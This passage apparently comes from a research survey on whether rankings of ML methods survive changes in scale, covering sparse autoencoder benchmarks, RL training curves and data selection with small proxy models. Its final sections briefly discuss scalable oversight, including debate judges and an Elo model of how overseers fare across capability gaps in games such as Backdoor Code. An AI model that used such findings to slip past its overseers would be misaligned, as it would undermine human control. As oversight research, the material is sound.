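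On Gemma-2-2B, at an L0 below 100, BatchTopK had the best reconstruction, followed by TopK, JumpReLU, Gated, Matryoshka, P-annealing, and ReLU. Matryoshka was only slightly behind BatchTopK. At an L0 of 40, Bussmann and colleagues report that Matryoshka explained 70% of the variance in activations and BatchTopK 72%.

Matryoshka also led on separating concepts. In the usual range of sparsity, it had the best score on five of the eight metrics. At an L0 of 40, its absorption rate was 0.05, compared with 0.49 for BatchTopK, and it used one latent to represent a word's first letter, while BatchTopK needed three. But above an L0 of 200, it was often not the best design. With the same model and dictionary size, Matryoshka ranks first or fifth depending on the metric.

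As dictionaries grew from 4,000 to 65,000 latents, loss recovered and automated interpretability generally improved for every design. Absorption got worse for every design, though only slightly for Matryoshka. SCR fell for most designs but generally rose for Matryoshka, widening its lead. Karvonen and colleagues call Matryoshka the only design that gets better at separating concepts as it grows. But in their detailed results, ReLU's SCR also rose between 16,000 and 65,000 latents, from the lowest starting point of any design.

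Training length may explain part of this pattern. Every SAE was trained on 500 million tokens, regardless of its width. Gao and colleagues found that the number of tokens an SAE needs to converge grows roughly as the number of latents to the power of 0.6 or 0.65. By that estimate, an SAE with sixteen times as many latents needs five or six times as many tokens, so the widest SAEs were probably the furthest from convergence.

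The two papers are not independent confirmation, because Bussmann and colleagues compared Matryoshka with the baseline SAEs from *SAEBench*, used its evaluation code and worked on the same layer of the same model.

On the smaller Pythia-160M, the reconstruction trends were similar, but Matryoshka had no lead on SCR. Karvonen and colleagues attribute this to the model, which probably represents concepts such as professions less clearly, so SCR has less to measure. That is plausible, but Gemma and Pythia differ in training data and architecture as well as size.

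The same study evaluated ready-made JumpReLU SAEs with up to a million latents on Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. The trends with dictionary size were similar on both models, but this comparison can't test a ranking of designs because it covers only one.

### Six settings on Pythia-160M and a reversal on GPT-2

*Beyond SAEs* (Choi, Lim and colleagues, 2026) trained each SAE with three seeds and measured whether it learned the same dictionary each time, which the earlier comparisons had not tested. The table shows the Pythia-160M results for four designs. Each cell gives the share of variance explained, followed by consistency, which is the average similarity between matching directions in dictionaries from different seeds, where 1 means identical.

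| Latents | L0 (approx.) | ReLU | TopK | BatchTopK | Matryoshka |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,072 | 32 | 0.84 / 0.90 | 0.90 / 0.84 | 0.91 / 0.83 | 0.90 / 0.71 |
| 3,072 | 64 | 0.89 / 0.88 | 0.93 / 0.79 | 0.93 / 0.78 | 0.92 / 0.66 |
| 3,072 | 128 | 0.90 / 0.84 | 0.95 / 0.70 | 0.95 / 0.69 | 0.94 / 0.58 |
| 6,144 | 32 | 0.86 / 0.89 | 0.91 / 0.81 | 0.92 / 0.82 | 0.91 / 0.68 |
| 6,144 | 64 | 0.90 / 0.87 | 0.93 / 0.75 | 0.94 / 0.76 | 0.93 / 0.64 |
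| 6,144 | 128 | 0.91 / 0.83 | 0.95 / 0.67 | 0.96 / 0.69 | 0.95 / 0.58 |

Matryoshka explains 0.01 less variance than BatchTopK in every row. The difference is no larger than the spread between seeds, but its direction never changes and matches the Gemma results. In all six rows, ReLU is the worst at reconstruction and the most consistent, and Matryoshka is the least consistent. Doubling the dictionary doesn't change these rankings. The only designs that swap places are TopK and BatchTopK, which are nearly tied.

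Matryoshka's last place on consistency fits *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), which cautions that nested training keeps the early latents general but doesn't guarantee that the same ones recur from run to run. ReLU's first place should be discounted somewhat, because 247 of its 3,072 latents in the first row were near-copies of others, and duplicates can inflate this score.

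On GPT-2 Small, the ranking of ReLU and TopK autoencoders by consistency score reversed as the dictionary grew, with L0 at about 32.

| Latents | ReLU | TopK | Dead latents in ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,072 | 0.91 | 0.83 | 6 |
| 6,144 | 0.79 | 0.82 | 845 |
| 12,288 | 0.42 | 0.80 | 7,243 |

The standard deviation between seeds was at most 0.01, so noise can't explain the reversal. The likely cause is dead latents, which made up more than half of the largest ReLU dictionary, while TopK had none. The reversal also depends on sparsity, since ReLU stayed ahead at all three widths when L0 was about 64 or 128. The problem may therefore be that very sparse, wide ReLU SAEs weren't trained properly, rather than a weakness of the design, and better protection against dead latents might remove the reversal.

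Choi and colleagues also ran sparse probing on 113 tasks, using the largest dictionaries at an L0 of about 128. On Pythia-160M, the best single latent scored 0.73 for BatchTopK and 0.72 for Matryoshka. On Gemma-2-2B, Matryoshka had beaten BatchTopK at sparse probing at every sparsity level. This is a second case of an advantage that appears on the 2B model but not on the 160M one, although the tasks, layers and training data also differed.

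### The smallest difference worth believing

Chanin, who co-wrote *SAEBench*, audited six metrics meant to measure overall SAE quality: sparse probing, sae-probes (sparse probing with 113 datasets instead of five), SCR, TPP, automated interpretability and RAVEL. In the first test, Chanin ran each metric five times, with different seeds, on the same published JumpReLU SAE for Gemma-2-2B with 65,000 latents. Since the SAE never changed, any spread in the scores was measurement noise.

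That spread gives a threshold for comparing two SAEs. If a single score has a standard deviation of σ, the difference between two independent scores has one of σ√2. With σ known exactly, a difference would need to exceed 1.96 × √2, or 2.77, standard deviations to be significant at the usual 5% level. But five runs give only a rough estimate of σ, which Chanin calls s. The appropriate multiplier then comes from the t-distribution with four degrees of freedom and is 2.776 instead of 1.96. The smallest reliable difference is therefore

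2.776 × √2 × s ≈ 3.93 s

| Metric | Mean score | s | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| sae-probes, five latents | 0.800 | 0.002 | 0.008 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.839 | 0.004 | 0.016 |
| SCR, ten latents removed | 0.174 | 0.008 | 0.031 |
| Sparse probing, one latent | 0.722 | 0.009 | 0.035 |
| TPP, 50 latents removed | 0.094 | 0.021 | 0.083 |
| SCR, 500 latents removed | 0.351 | 0.022 | 0.086 |

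For TPP, the threshold is almost as large as the score, so evaluating each SAE once gives very little evidence about which is better.

Averaging several evaluations of each SAE lowers the threshold. With S runs per SAE, it is t × s × √(2/S), where t has 2S − 2 degrees of freedom. This is about 2.3 s for three runs and 1.5 s for five. (Chanin's text gives 1.6 s and 1.0 s, which leave out the √2 in the formula.) The thresholds vary somewhat between SAEs, and they cover only the noise in evaluating a finished SAE, not the additional noise from retraining it with a new seed.

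Chanin measured that extra noise with four Matryoshka variants that differed in one setting, each trained with three seeds. For SCR with ten latents removed, the variant accounted for 9% of the variation in scores, the training seed for 45%, and changes between checkpoints for the rest. A different variant scored highest with each seed. Only seven of 34 scores clearly reflected the choice of variant: four measures of basic properties such as reconstruction error, two versions of sae-probes, and one RAVEL score.

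### Testing the metrics on known features

A metric can give consistent results and still measure the wrong thing. To test for this, Chanin built artificial activations from 16,384 known features and trained 35 SAEs on them, covering five designs at seven sparsity levels. Because the features are known, each SAE's true quality can be measured by how well its dictionary matches them. A good metric should rank the SAEs in roughly the same order as their true quality. Chanin checked this with a rank correlation (1 for the same order, 0 for unrelated orders, −1 for opposite ones).

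Sparse probing did reasonably well. With 16 latents, its correlations ranged from 0.49 to 0.87 across types of task that the SAEs should have been able to handle. But on the simplest tasks, almost every SAE scored above 99% even though their true quality varied a lot, so the metric could not distinguish good SAEs from very good ones.

With ten latents removed, TPP scores had almost no correlation with SAE quality (−0.03). SCR's correlation with quality was 0.65 with ten latents removed, but with 500 removed it fell to −0.64, so better SAEs tended to score worse. Chanin also built a perfect SAE directly from the true features. With ten latents removed, SCR ranked it below 11 of the 35 trained SAEs.

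Chanin's third test tracked scores through training, on the assumption that a trained SAE should score higher than a barely trained one. With 500 latents removed, both SCR and TPP fell during training. With 20 removed, as in the main results of *SAEBench*, SCR fell by about 0.07 per billion tokens for both BatchTopK SAEs and barely changed for the Matryoshka SAE with an L0 of 50.

Chanin treats this decline in SCR as a fault in the metric. But if training for sparsity encourages absorption, BatchTopK SAEs may really become worse at isolating concepts as they train, and the lower scores would be accurate. Either way, Matryoshka's lead over BatchTopK on SCR depends on how long both have trained. The low rank of the perfect SAE is stronger evidence against SCR, because it can't reflect a real flaw in the SAE.

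Chanin recommends dropping both SCR and TPP, which provide some of the evidence for Matryoshka. The audit left out the absorption metric because it is meant to detect one specific fault, so the audit gives no reason to doubt the difference in absorption scores (0.05 versus 0.49). Matryoshka also scored better on sparse probing and RAVEL, two metrics that did comparatively well in the audit.

### When the metric causes the reversal

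The audit's repeated evaluations include two published JumpReLU SAEs for the same layer of Gemma-2-2B, one with 16,000 latents and one with 65,000. The table shows averages over five runs.

| Metric | 16,000 latents | 65,000 latents | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| sae-probes, five latents | 0.806 | 0.800 | Smaller dictionary |
| Automated interpretability | 0.820 | 0.839 | Larger dictionary |
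| RAVEL, overall separation | 0.696 | 0.706 | Larger dictionary |
| SCR, ten latents removed | 0.287 | 0.174 | Smaller dictionary |
| SCR, 500 latents removed | 0.302 | 0.351 | Larger dictionary, barely beyond noise |
| TPP, ten latents removed | 0.037 | 0.025 | Too close to call |

Which SAE looks better depends on the metric and, for SCR, also on how many latents the test removes. Evaluation noise is too small to explain most of these differences. Suppose one design beats another on SCR at 16,000 latents but loses at 65,000. Their order by quality might really have reversed, or width might affect each design's SCR score differently for reasons that have little to do with quality. Running more seeds can't show which explanation is right, but repeating the comparison with metrics that work in different ways would help.

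Chanin measured how well the metrics agree. The average correlation between the rankings from two metrics was 0.44 for four very different SAEs (BatchTopK and Matryoshka, each at two sparsity levels) and 0.08, close to no agreement, for the four similar Matryoshka variants. Four SAEs are too few for precise figures, but the contrast matters because most proposed improvements are small changes to an existing design. With so little agreement, a researcher who tries enough metrics will probably find one on which the order reverses between two sizes.

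Even the most reliable metric, sae-probes, can't detect wrong dictionary directions, because probing uses only how strongly each latent activates. Chanin shuffled the dictionary directions of a working SAE, so that each latent added the wrong direction to the reconstruction, and the sae-probes score stayed at 0.881. RAVEL's separation score fell from 0.697 to 0.290. SCR and TPP fell to about zero, so they do detect a broken dictionary despite their faults.

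### Simple baselines and the replies

A ranking of SAE designs matters less if a simpler method beats them all. According to Chanin's summary, two papers from 2025 found that this happens on some tasks. Kantamneni and colleagues, in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, compared probes built on SAE latents with ordinary logistic regression. The SAE probes did worse when labelled data were scarce, when labels contained errors and when the test data differed from the training data. A dictionary of clean concepts might have been expected to help in these conditions.

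In *AxBench*, Wu and colleagues tested ways of steering a model's output towards a concept. SAEs did worse than asking for the concept in a prompt, and worse than a difference in means, which subtracts the average activation on texts without the concept from the average on texts with it. A Google DeepMind team also got disappointing results from SAEs on a safety-related probing task and gave SAE research lower priority.

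Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), cited in *CE-Bench* (2025), argue that SAEs are good for steering if researchers select the right features. If so, at least some of the poor steering results come from how people choose latents rather than from the dictionary itself. A ranking of SAE designs by steering could then change with the selection method, much as the ranking of PPO and DPO changed with tuning.

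Karvonen and colleagues accept that baselines beat SAEs on several of their tasks. They keep some of those tasks as diagnostics because recognising a known concept is a sign of a good dictionary, even when a direct classifier recognises it better. In their automated interpretability tests, SAE latents were much easier to describe than the model's neurons or principal components.

The broader defence of SAEs is that they can find concepts nobody was looking for, whereas logistic regression and the difference in means need labelled examples of a known concept. If that is the main reason to use an SAE, the baseline comparisons don't measure its chief advantage, and neither do most of the metrics that rank the designs. Sparse probing, absorption, RAVEL, SCR and TPP all start from concepts that researchers chose in advance, and they examine only a small fraction of each dictionary.

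## Small runs as predictors: reinforcement-learning recipes and training data

Most of the comparisons so far cover only a few model sizes or training lengths. Researchers outside alignment have measured much more directly how well small or short runs predict large ones, in work on reinforcement learning for mathematical reasoning and on the choice of pretraining data. These studies don't test alignment methods, which may be easier or harder to rank. But they show how often an early lead lasts when researchers check systematically, and how a shared training setting alone can reverse a ranking.

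### A curve with a ceiling

Reinforcement learning for reasoning can now take tens of thousands of GPU-hours, so developers would like to choose a recipe from the first part of a run. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, fitted an S-shaped (sigmoid) curve to each run:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

The pass rate R(C) is the share of attempts at held-out maths problems that the model gets right after C GPU-hours of training. R₀ is the pass rate before training, and A is the ceiling the run approaches. C_mid is the number of GPU-hours at which the model has made half of its eventual gain. B measures efficiency, and a larger B makes the curve steeper. To measure R, the researchers gave the model 16 attempts at each of 1,000 problems after every 100 updates.

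Two of their runs show how a recipe that leads early can later fall behind. The fitted values were A = 0.610, B = 1.92 and C_mid = 2,542 with 768 answers per update, and A = 0.645, B = 1.70 and C_mid = 10,909 with 2,048. The table shows the formula's results for these values, assuming that the model solves 30% of problems before training.

| GPU-hours | Pass rate, batch 768 | Pass rate, batch 2,048 |
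|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 54.4% | 37.2% |
| 16,000 | 60.1% | 52.7% |
| 50,000 | 60.9% | 62.1% |
| 100,000 | 61.0% | 63.7% |

The curves for the smaller and larger batches cross at about 38,000 GPU-hours. They would cross at about 45,000 if the starting pass rate were 20%, and at about 30,000 if it were 40%. A team that stopped both runs at 16,000 GPU-hours would find the smaller batch seven points ahead and prefer it. Letting the model write longer answers had a similar effect, slowing early progress but raising the ceiling from 0.610 to 0.645.

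Comparing ceilings instead of current scores would avoid this mistake if a short run is enough to estimate the ceiling. Across three repeats of one recipe, the fitted ceiling varied by at most 0.015 in either direction, so Khatri and colleagues treat differences below 0.02 as noise. The ceilings for the two batch sizes differ by more than that. But the fit for the larger batch used data from up to 50,000 GPU-hours, by which time the curves had crossed, so this comparison doesn't show that anyone could have predicted the crossing.

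### Forecasting the rest of a run

The longest run trained an 8B model for 100,000 GPU-hours. A sigmoid curve fitted to the first half closely matched the second half, and its ceiling of 0.645 was close to where the run levelled off. A power law, the usual choice for pretraining, did much worse when fitted to the same data, predicting that the model would eventually solve every problem. The sigmoid also worked for Llama 4 Scout, a larger model, where a fit to the first 16,000 GPU-hours predicted the results up to 45,000.

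These forecasts extend a run to between two and three times its length without changing the model. The formula has no term for model size, and the 8B curves would not have predicted Scout's much higher ceiling of 0.710. The study therefore tests whether a ranking of recipes holds as training gets longer, not whether it holds as models grow.

The choice of curve matters too. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, compared the sigmoid with a log-linear fit, in which each doubling of compute adds the same number of points:

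R(C) = R₀ + b log(C/C_ref)

A 14B Qwen3 model was trained with GRPO, once on maths problems alone and once on maths and code. Log-linear and sigmoid curves were fitted to the first 200 updates of each run, and training then continued to 350 updates, which nearly doubled the compute. The two curves were hard to tell apart over the first 200 updates. After that, the maths-only run stayed closer to the log-linear forecast, while the run on maths and code levelled off, as in the sigmoid forecast. Forecasts were also more reliable for maths benchmarks than for coding and planning.

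Ceilings fitted to runs this short can be very uncertain. For the run on maths and code, the fitted ceiling on the coding benchmark LiveCodeBench was 48.5% with compute measured in GPU-hours and 38.0% with compute measured in updates, though both figures come from the same model and the same scores. On AIME 2024, a maths competition, the two ceilings were 46.6% and 45.8%. Ranking recipes by their fitted ceilings might therefore be usable on AIME 2024 but not on LiveCodeBench.

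### Recipes and losses at 8B

Khatri and colleagues compared their own recipe, ScaleRL, with four others based on published recipes from DeepSeek, Qwen, Magistral and MiniMax. ScaleRL had the highest ceiling (0.61). The DeepSeek recipe, which uses GRPO, became unstable after about 6,000 GPU-hours because too many answers ran past the length limit. A sigmoid can only rise and level off, so it can't forecast that kind of failure.

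They also compared three loss functions that use ρ, the probability the current model gives a token divided by the probability given by the earlier version of the model that generated it. Under DAPO, a variant of GRPO, the model stops learning from a token in a good answer once ρ passes a limit such as 1.26. CISPO keeps the token and only caps its weight. If ρ is 1.5, such a token would have no effect under DAPO but a weight of 1.5 under CISPO with a cap of 5. GSPO uses one ratio for the whole answer.

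CISPO and GSPO both reached much higher ceilings than DAPO, and CISPO was slightly ahead of GSPO late in training. But when Khatri and colleagues put the DAPO loss into the finished ScaleRL recipe, the ceiling stayed within the margin of error and only efficiency fell, with B dropping from 2.01 to 1.77. Similarly, more precise arithmetic in the model's final layer raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61 in an early version of the recipe but made little difference in the finished one.

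A method can lose its advantage while the model stays the same size, just because the rest of the recipe has improved. Large training runs usually have better-developed recipes than small experiments, so this loss is easy to mistake for an effect of scale.

One result in the study hints that model size affects how the losses compare. GSPO runs sometimes diverged on the 8B model, but restarting from an earlier checkpoint fixed them. On the larger Scout model, repeated restarts did not help, and the researchers looked for a bug but found none. Two losses that were nearly tied at 8B may therefore perform very differently on a larger model, although this evidence comes from failed runs, not a controlled comparison.

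### Why CISPO may have failed on small models

CISPO succeeded at 8B, but in Li's comparison of training algorithms it collapsed at 0.5B and 1.5B. Model size could explain the difference, but the implementation is a more likely cause.

When the model in training has just written the answers, ρ is 1 for every token, and CISPO and GRPO push the model in the same direction, apart from details such as how they average over tokens. Li's runs made only about 150 updates at a low learning rate, so ρ should have stayed close to 1 unless the answers were stale. SGRPO, that study's version of GRPO, did well at 1.5B. Two nearly identical updates shouldn't produce one of the best models and one of the worst at any size.

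A coding error or an unsuitable setting would explain the collapse more easily. At 8B, CISPO performed about equally well with caps of 4, 5 and 8, so a slightly wrong cap is probably not enough to cause it. Larger errors can matter, as when GSPO's published limits worked poorly for Khatri and colleagues, who had to raise them more than tenfold. Training can also suffer when the software that generates the answers and the software that updates the model compute slightly different probabilities, because that distorts ρ. Running the same code at 1.5B and 8B would show whether size contributes.

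### Counting the pairs in the right order

The second line of work tests whether small models can identify the best pretraining data for large ones. In *DataDecide* (2025), Magnusson, Tai and colleagues trained models of 14 sizes, from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, on 25 datasets. Some datasets came from different sources, while others were the same web text filtered or mixed differently.

They scored each small size by its decision accuracy. For every pair of datasets, they checked whether the small models put the two in the same order as the 1B models. If C pairs agree and D pairs disagree, then

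decision accuracy = C / (C + D)

With 25 datasets there are 300 pairs, and guessing would get about half of them right. Kendall's tau, a standard measure of agreement between two rankings, uses the same counts:

τ = (C − D) / (C + D)

Adding 1 to tau and halving the result gives

(τ + 1)/2 = [(C − D) + (C + D)] / 2(C + D) = C / (C + D)

which is the decision accuracy. A decision accuracy of 80% therefore means a tau of 0.6.

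Another common measure, Spearman's rank correlation, also takes account of how far each item moves. If d is the difference between an item's two positions and n is the number of items, it equals

1 − 6 Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

Suppose that large models rank four datasets in the order W, X, Y, Z. The table shows how the measures rate three possible rankings from small models.

| Order on small models | Pairs reversed | Decision accuracy | Kendall's tau | Spearman |
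|---|---|---|---|---|
| W, X, Z, Y | 1 of 6 | 83% | 0.67 | 0.80 |
| X, W, Z, Y | 2 of 6 | 67% | 0.33 | 0.60 |
| X, Y, W, Z | 2 of 6 | 67% | 0.33 | 0.40 |

Spearman's correlation is lowest in the last row because the best dataset falls two places. None of the measures gives extra weight to first place, but someone who only wants the best dataset would choose correctly in the first row and wrongly in the other two.

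### How well small models order 25 datasets

Models with 150 million parameters reached a decision accuracy of about 80% on the average of ten multiple-choice benchmarks. Training data increased in proportion to parameter count, so a 150M run took about 2% of the compute of a 1B run.

The other 20% of pairs, about 60, came out in the wrong order. Some of these errors matter little because the two datasets are nearly equal, but decision accuracy counts them as heavily as confusing a good dataset with a bad one. Noise also limits how high decision accuracy can go. Magnusson and colleagues averaged three seeds for each dataset at 1B, where for some datasets the standard deviation between seeds was as high as two points on most benchmarks.

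They also tried eight ways of fitting a trend to results at several small sizes and extrapolating it to 1B. None gave better decisions for the same compute than ranking the datasets at one small size. This is surprising, because only extrapolation can predict that one dataset will overtake another. Magnusson and colleagues take the 80% figure as a sign that true crossings are fairly uncommon, but they also saw the measured trends cross often and found it hard to separate real crossings from noise. Extrapolation magnifies the noise in small runs, which may cancel out the benefit of predicting crossings.

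Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry (2025), in *Small-to-Large Generalization*, found similar stability with ten training datasets. The losses of 57M models correlated strongly with those of 760M models on most tests, although the small models used 175 times less compute. This held even on some tests where the small models' answers were no better than guesses. The smallest models, at 40M, predicted less reliably on two question-answering tests. Several of the datasets came from entirely different sources, such as Wikipedia, and differences that large are easier to detect than those between two versions of a filter.

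### Which benchmarks predict well

The average over ten benchmarks hides large differences between them. Results from very small models could be used to predict the order of datasets on ARC Easy, a set of school science questions. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, predictions were little better than chance even with models close to the target size.

In *Signal and Noise*, Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) explain much of this with two quantities. A benchmark's signal is the gap between the best and worst models' scores, divided by the average score. Its noise is the standard deviation of one model's score over its last few checkpoints, divided by that model's average. If models score between 30 and 40 with an average of 35, and a model that also averages 35 has a standard deviation of 0.5 over its last few checkpoints, the signal-to-noise ratio is (10/35)/(0.5/35), or 20. Across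 benchmarks, this ratio had a correlation of 0.79 with decision accuracy, while signal or noise alone predicted it poorly.

Replacing the usual score with bits per byte can improve the ratio. Bits per byte measures how low a probability the model assigns to the correct answer, adjusted for the answer's length, so it can show progress before a model starts answering correctly. The table shows the ratio for 1B models and the decision accuracy from 150M to 1B.

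| Benchmark | Ratio, usual score | Decision accuracy, usual score | Ratio, bits per byte | Decision accuracy, bits per byte |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 9.8 | 89.0% | 35.9 | 92.0% |
| HellaSwag (common sense) | 11.8 | 74.3% | 14.9 | 95.3% |
| PIQA (everyday physics) | 4.2 | 73.3% | 8.8 | 72.7% |
| HumanEval (code) | 6.1 | 74.3% | 25.1 | 95.7% |
| GSM8K (maths) | 1.2 | 46.0% | 7.0 | 76.7% |

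On GSM8K, the usual score at 150M predicted which dataset would be better at 1B no more accurately than guessing, so a reversal between those sizes on that benchmark would be uninformative. Using bits per byte raised decision accuracy to 76.7%, but this figure uses bits per byte at both sizes. It shows that small models can predict which dataset gives the 1B model the best bits per byte, which may not be the dataset that gives it the most correct answers.

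Magnusson and colleagues tested that distinction using the probability of the correct answer. On two coding benchmarks, small models' probabilities predicted how often the 1B models got the answer right, with a decision accuracy of about 80%. On GSM8K and another maths benchmark, small models' probabilities predicted the 1B models' probabilities but not their accuracy.

Koh, Suk and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting LLM Reasoning Performance with Small Proxy Model*, had the same problem with competition maths, where a 1B model's accuracy declined during training while larger models improved. They had a frontier model write out its reasoning and measured the probability the small model assigned to that text, giving more weight to tokens the frontier model was more confident about. With this metric, models under 100M parameters ranked the 25 datasets from *DataDecide* with 80.8% accuracy. However,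 that test used science and common-sense questions, so it doesn't show that the metric can rank datasets for maths.

Simpler changes also helped. Averaging each model's last few checkpoints raised decision accuracy from 68.9% to 71.3% on a score combining 30 benchmarks. For MMLU, Heineman and colleagues kept only the 16 subjects with the best ratios, which raised decision accuracy by 2.6 points even though it made the test much shorter.

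### When the learning rate picks the winner

*DataDecide* used the same training settings for every dataset at a given size. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, argue that this can make the results depend on the settings as much as on the data. Developers usually tune a large model's training settings for the dataset they have chosen, so they want the dataset that does best after tuning.

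Wang and colleagues carried out more than 20,000 training runs on 23 datasets. In one comparison, a 125M model did better when trained on DCLM, a widely used web dataset, than on a version with stricter removal of repeated text. A slightly higher learning rate reversed the order, both on validation loss and on the average of five benchmarks. The results are averages over three seeds, and a researcher might reasonably choose either learning rate.

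They explain the reversal by considering a single update. If g is the gradient on the training data, g_val is the gradient on the validation data and η is the learning rate, the validation loss changes by approximately

−η (g_val · g) + (η²/2) gᵀHg

The first term is the improvement from moving in a useful direction. The second corrects for the curvature of the loss, described by the matrix H, and grows with the square of the learning rate. Suppose g_val · g is 1.0 for dataset A and 0.9 for dataset B, while gᵀHg is 10 for A and 4 for B (invented numbers). At a learning rate of 0.01, A lowers the loss more than B does (0.0095 versus 0.0088), but at 0.1, B lowers it more (0.07 versus 0.05).

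Their remedy is to train the small models with a learning rate 10 to 100 times lower than usual, so that the first term dominates. They then compared the small models' rankings with those from a larger GPT-2 model tuned separately for each dataset. The Spearman correlation was below 0.75 with standard learning rates, but rose above 0.92 with reduced rates for small models from all three families tested (GPT-2, Pythia and OPT). If the scores are jointly normal, correlations of 0.75 and 0.92 correspond to decision accuracies of about 78% and 88%.

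When the small runs used standard learning rates, training the large model on their top-ranked dataset, or one of the top few, could result in a validation loss more than 0.25 above the best available. Reduced learning rates brought that gap close to zero.

The same problem can make two training methods falsely appear to switch rank between model sizes. In this invented example, method A is three points better at both sizes when each method uses its best learning rate.

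| | A, small | B, small | A, large | B, large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best rate for each method | 60 | 57 | 75 | 72 |
| One shared rate | 55 | 57 | 75 | 67 |

The shared rate happens to suit B on the small model and A on the large one. A researcher who saw only the second row would report that A overtakes B as models grow, and repeating the runs with new seeds would give the same result. Li's comparison used one learning rate for every method and size, which could explain at least some of its changes in ranking.

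Reducing the learning rate may not make comparisons of alignment methods more reliable. Wang and colleagues changed only the data, not the loss function, and their proof covers a much simpler kind of model than a language model. SFT, DPO and PPO have different loss functions, and the method that improves a model fastest with very small updates may not be the one that improves it most in the end. Fine-tuning runs are also short, so a very low rate might leave every model almost unchanged. Tuning each method separately at each size takes more runs but avoids both problems.

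## Parameter count, capability gap and model family as separate dimensions

Tuning each method at each size removes one source of false reversals, but a real reversal could still result from parameter count, the capability gap between a model and its supervisor, or the way the developer trained the model. Most checks changed more than one of these at once. The table shows one main comparison from each of the eight groups.

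| Methods compared | What varied | Range | Held fixed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO and iterative DPO on code (Xu and colleagues) | Parameter count | 7B to 34B | Family, problems, reward | Order held |
| SFT and preference methods (Li) | Parameter count, and LoRA at 7B | 0.5B to 7B | Family, learning rate, test | Order reversed, partly because of the scorer |
| Adversarial training and no defence (Howe and colleagues) | Parameter count | 7.6M to 11.6B | Family, tasks | Order held |
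| Confidence loss and plain training (Burns and colleagues) | Teacher, student and gap | Ten-million-fold in compute | Architecture, pretraining data | Slightly behind at first, far ahead at the widest gap |
| Agents' methods and no treatment (Chen and colleagues; Anthropic) | Parameter count, sometimes family; also data and training system on Claude Sonnet 4 | Up to 4.7 times larger; Sonnet 4's size is not public | Method | Order held in ten cases, lead lost on Sonnet 4 |
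| Debate and the judge alone (Kenton and colleagues) | Judge's ability and family | Gemma 7B to Gemini Pro 1.5 | Debaters, questions | Order changed with the judge when nothing was hidden |
| ReLU and TopK autoencoders (Choi and colleagues) | Dictionary size | 3,072 to 12,288 latents | Model, sparsity | Order reversed on consistency |
| Pretraining datasets (Magnusson and colleagues) | Parameter count | 150M to 1B | Family, benchmarks | About 80% of pairs kept their order |

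No row varies only the capability gap, and none changes the model family while keeping capability fixed. But family can matter even when size stays the same. DPO and KTO ranked in the opposite order on Llama and Qwen2 models of about 7B parameters.

A large effect of model size on scores is not evidence that size changes the ranking of methods, because a rise that all methods share leaves their order unchanged. Li puts model scale at the top of a list of design choices, worth about 50 points, and the loss function at the bottom, worth about one. The 50 points measure how much scores rise as models grow, not whether the methods change order.

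### How the three come apart

Parameter count is a poor guide to capability across model families. Before any attack, Howe and colleagues' 0.5B Qwen2.5 classifier did about as well as their 11.6B Pythia classifier. The Qwen2.5 model scored 95.0% on film reviews and 67.0% on choosing the more helpful conversation, while the Pythia model scored 95.5% and 60.9%.

The amount of pretraining text may explain much of this. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) uses a standard estimate of training compute, C ≈ 6ND, where N is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens. By this estimate, the largest Pythia model, with 12B parameters and about 300 billion tokens, took roughly 2.2 × 10²² operations. If the smallest Qwen2.5 model, with 0.5B parameters, saw all 18 trillion tokens of its family's data, it took 5.4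 × 10²², two and a half times the compute with a twenty-fourth of the parameters.

Newer models also get more out of the same compute. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the compute needed for a given capability falls about sixfold a year, with a range from no change to fiftyfold. On its capability scale, GPT-4o-mini and the original GPT-4 are roughly level, at 1.66 and 1.60. The difference equals about six weeks of progress at the frontier. OpenAI has published neither model's size, but it marketed GPT-4o-mini as a small model.

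Size and gap are harder to separate, because a growing student with a fixed supervisor changes both. Let s be the student's capability and w the supervisor's, and suppose that method A's lead over method B is

D = a + b·s + c·(s − w)

where b is the effect of the student's level and c the effect of the gap. If w never changes, this becomes

D = (a − c·w) + (b + c)·s

and the experiment can measure only the sum b + c. With b = −0.2 and c = 0.5 (invented numbers), A's lead grows by 0.3 points for each point of student capability. Nobody looking at that result could tell that the lead would shrink if the supervisor improved as fast as the student.

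Which quantity matters depends on the plan for oversight. If people supervise increasingly strong models, w stays roughly fixed and the sum is the quantity to measure. If each model supervises a slightly stronger successor, the gap stays constant and whether the lead lasts depends only on b.

Changing the model family also changes the data and earlier training. Pythia's pretraining text is public, while Qwen2.5's is not, and much of it came from larger models. Robustness varied less with size in Qwen2.5 than in Pythia. Howe and colleagues attribute this partly to Qwen2.5's narrower range of sizes and suspect that its pretraining data also contributed. A researcher who added the safety-trained Qwen2.5 chat models to a chart of Pythia results might mistake the effect of safety training for an effect of size.

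### A grid that separates them

Suppose each model has a capability score from some index. Each cell in the grid below shows the gap between a supervisor's score and a student's, and researchers would run both methods in every filled cell.

| | Student at 40 | Student at 60 | Student at 80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervisor at 20 | 20 | 40 | 60 |
| Supervisor at 40 | – | 20 | 40 |
| Supervisor at 60 | – | – | 20 |

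Comparing results down a column keeps the student fixed and changes the gap, which gives c. Comparing them along the diagonal keeps the gap at 20 while both models improve, which gives b. Comparing them along a row repeats the usual experiment, which mixes the two effects. Burns and colleagues point out that their set-up works with any pair of models, so most of this grid needs no new technique.

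Testing the same gap at several capability levels is worth the extra runs because the gap's effect can depend on the level. In Engels and colleagues' Elo model, oversight across a fixed gap gets easier at higher levels in Mafia and Debate, where general ability helps the overseer more than its opponent. The reverse holds in Backdoor Code.

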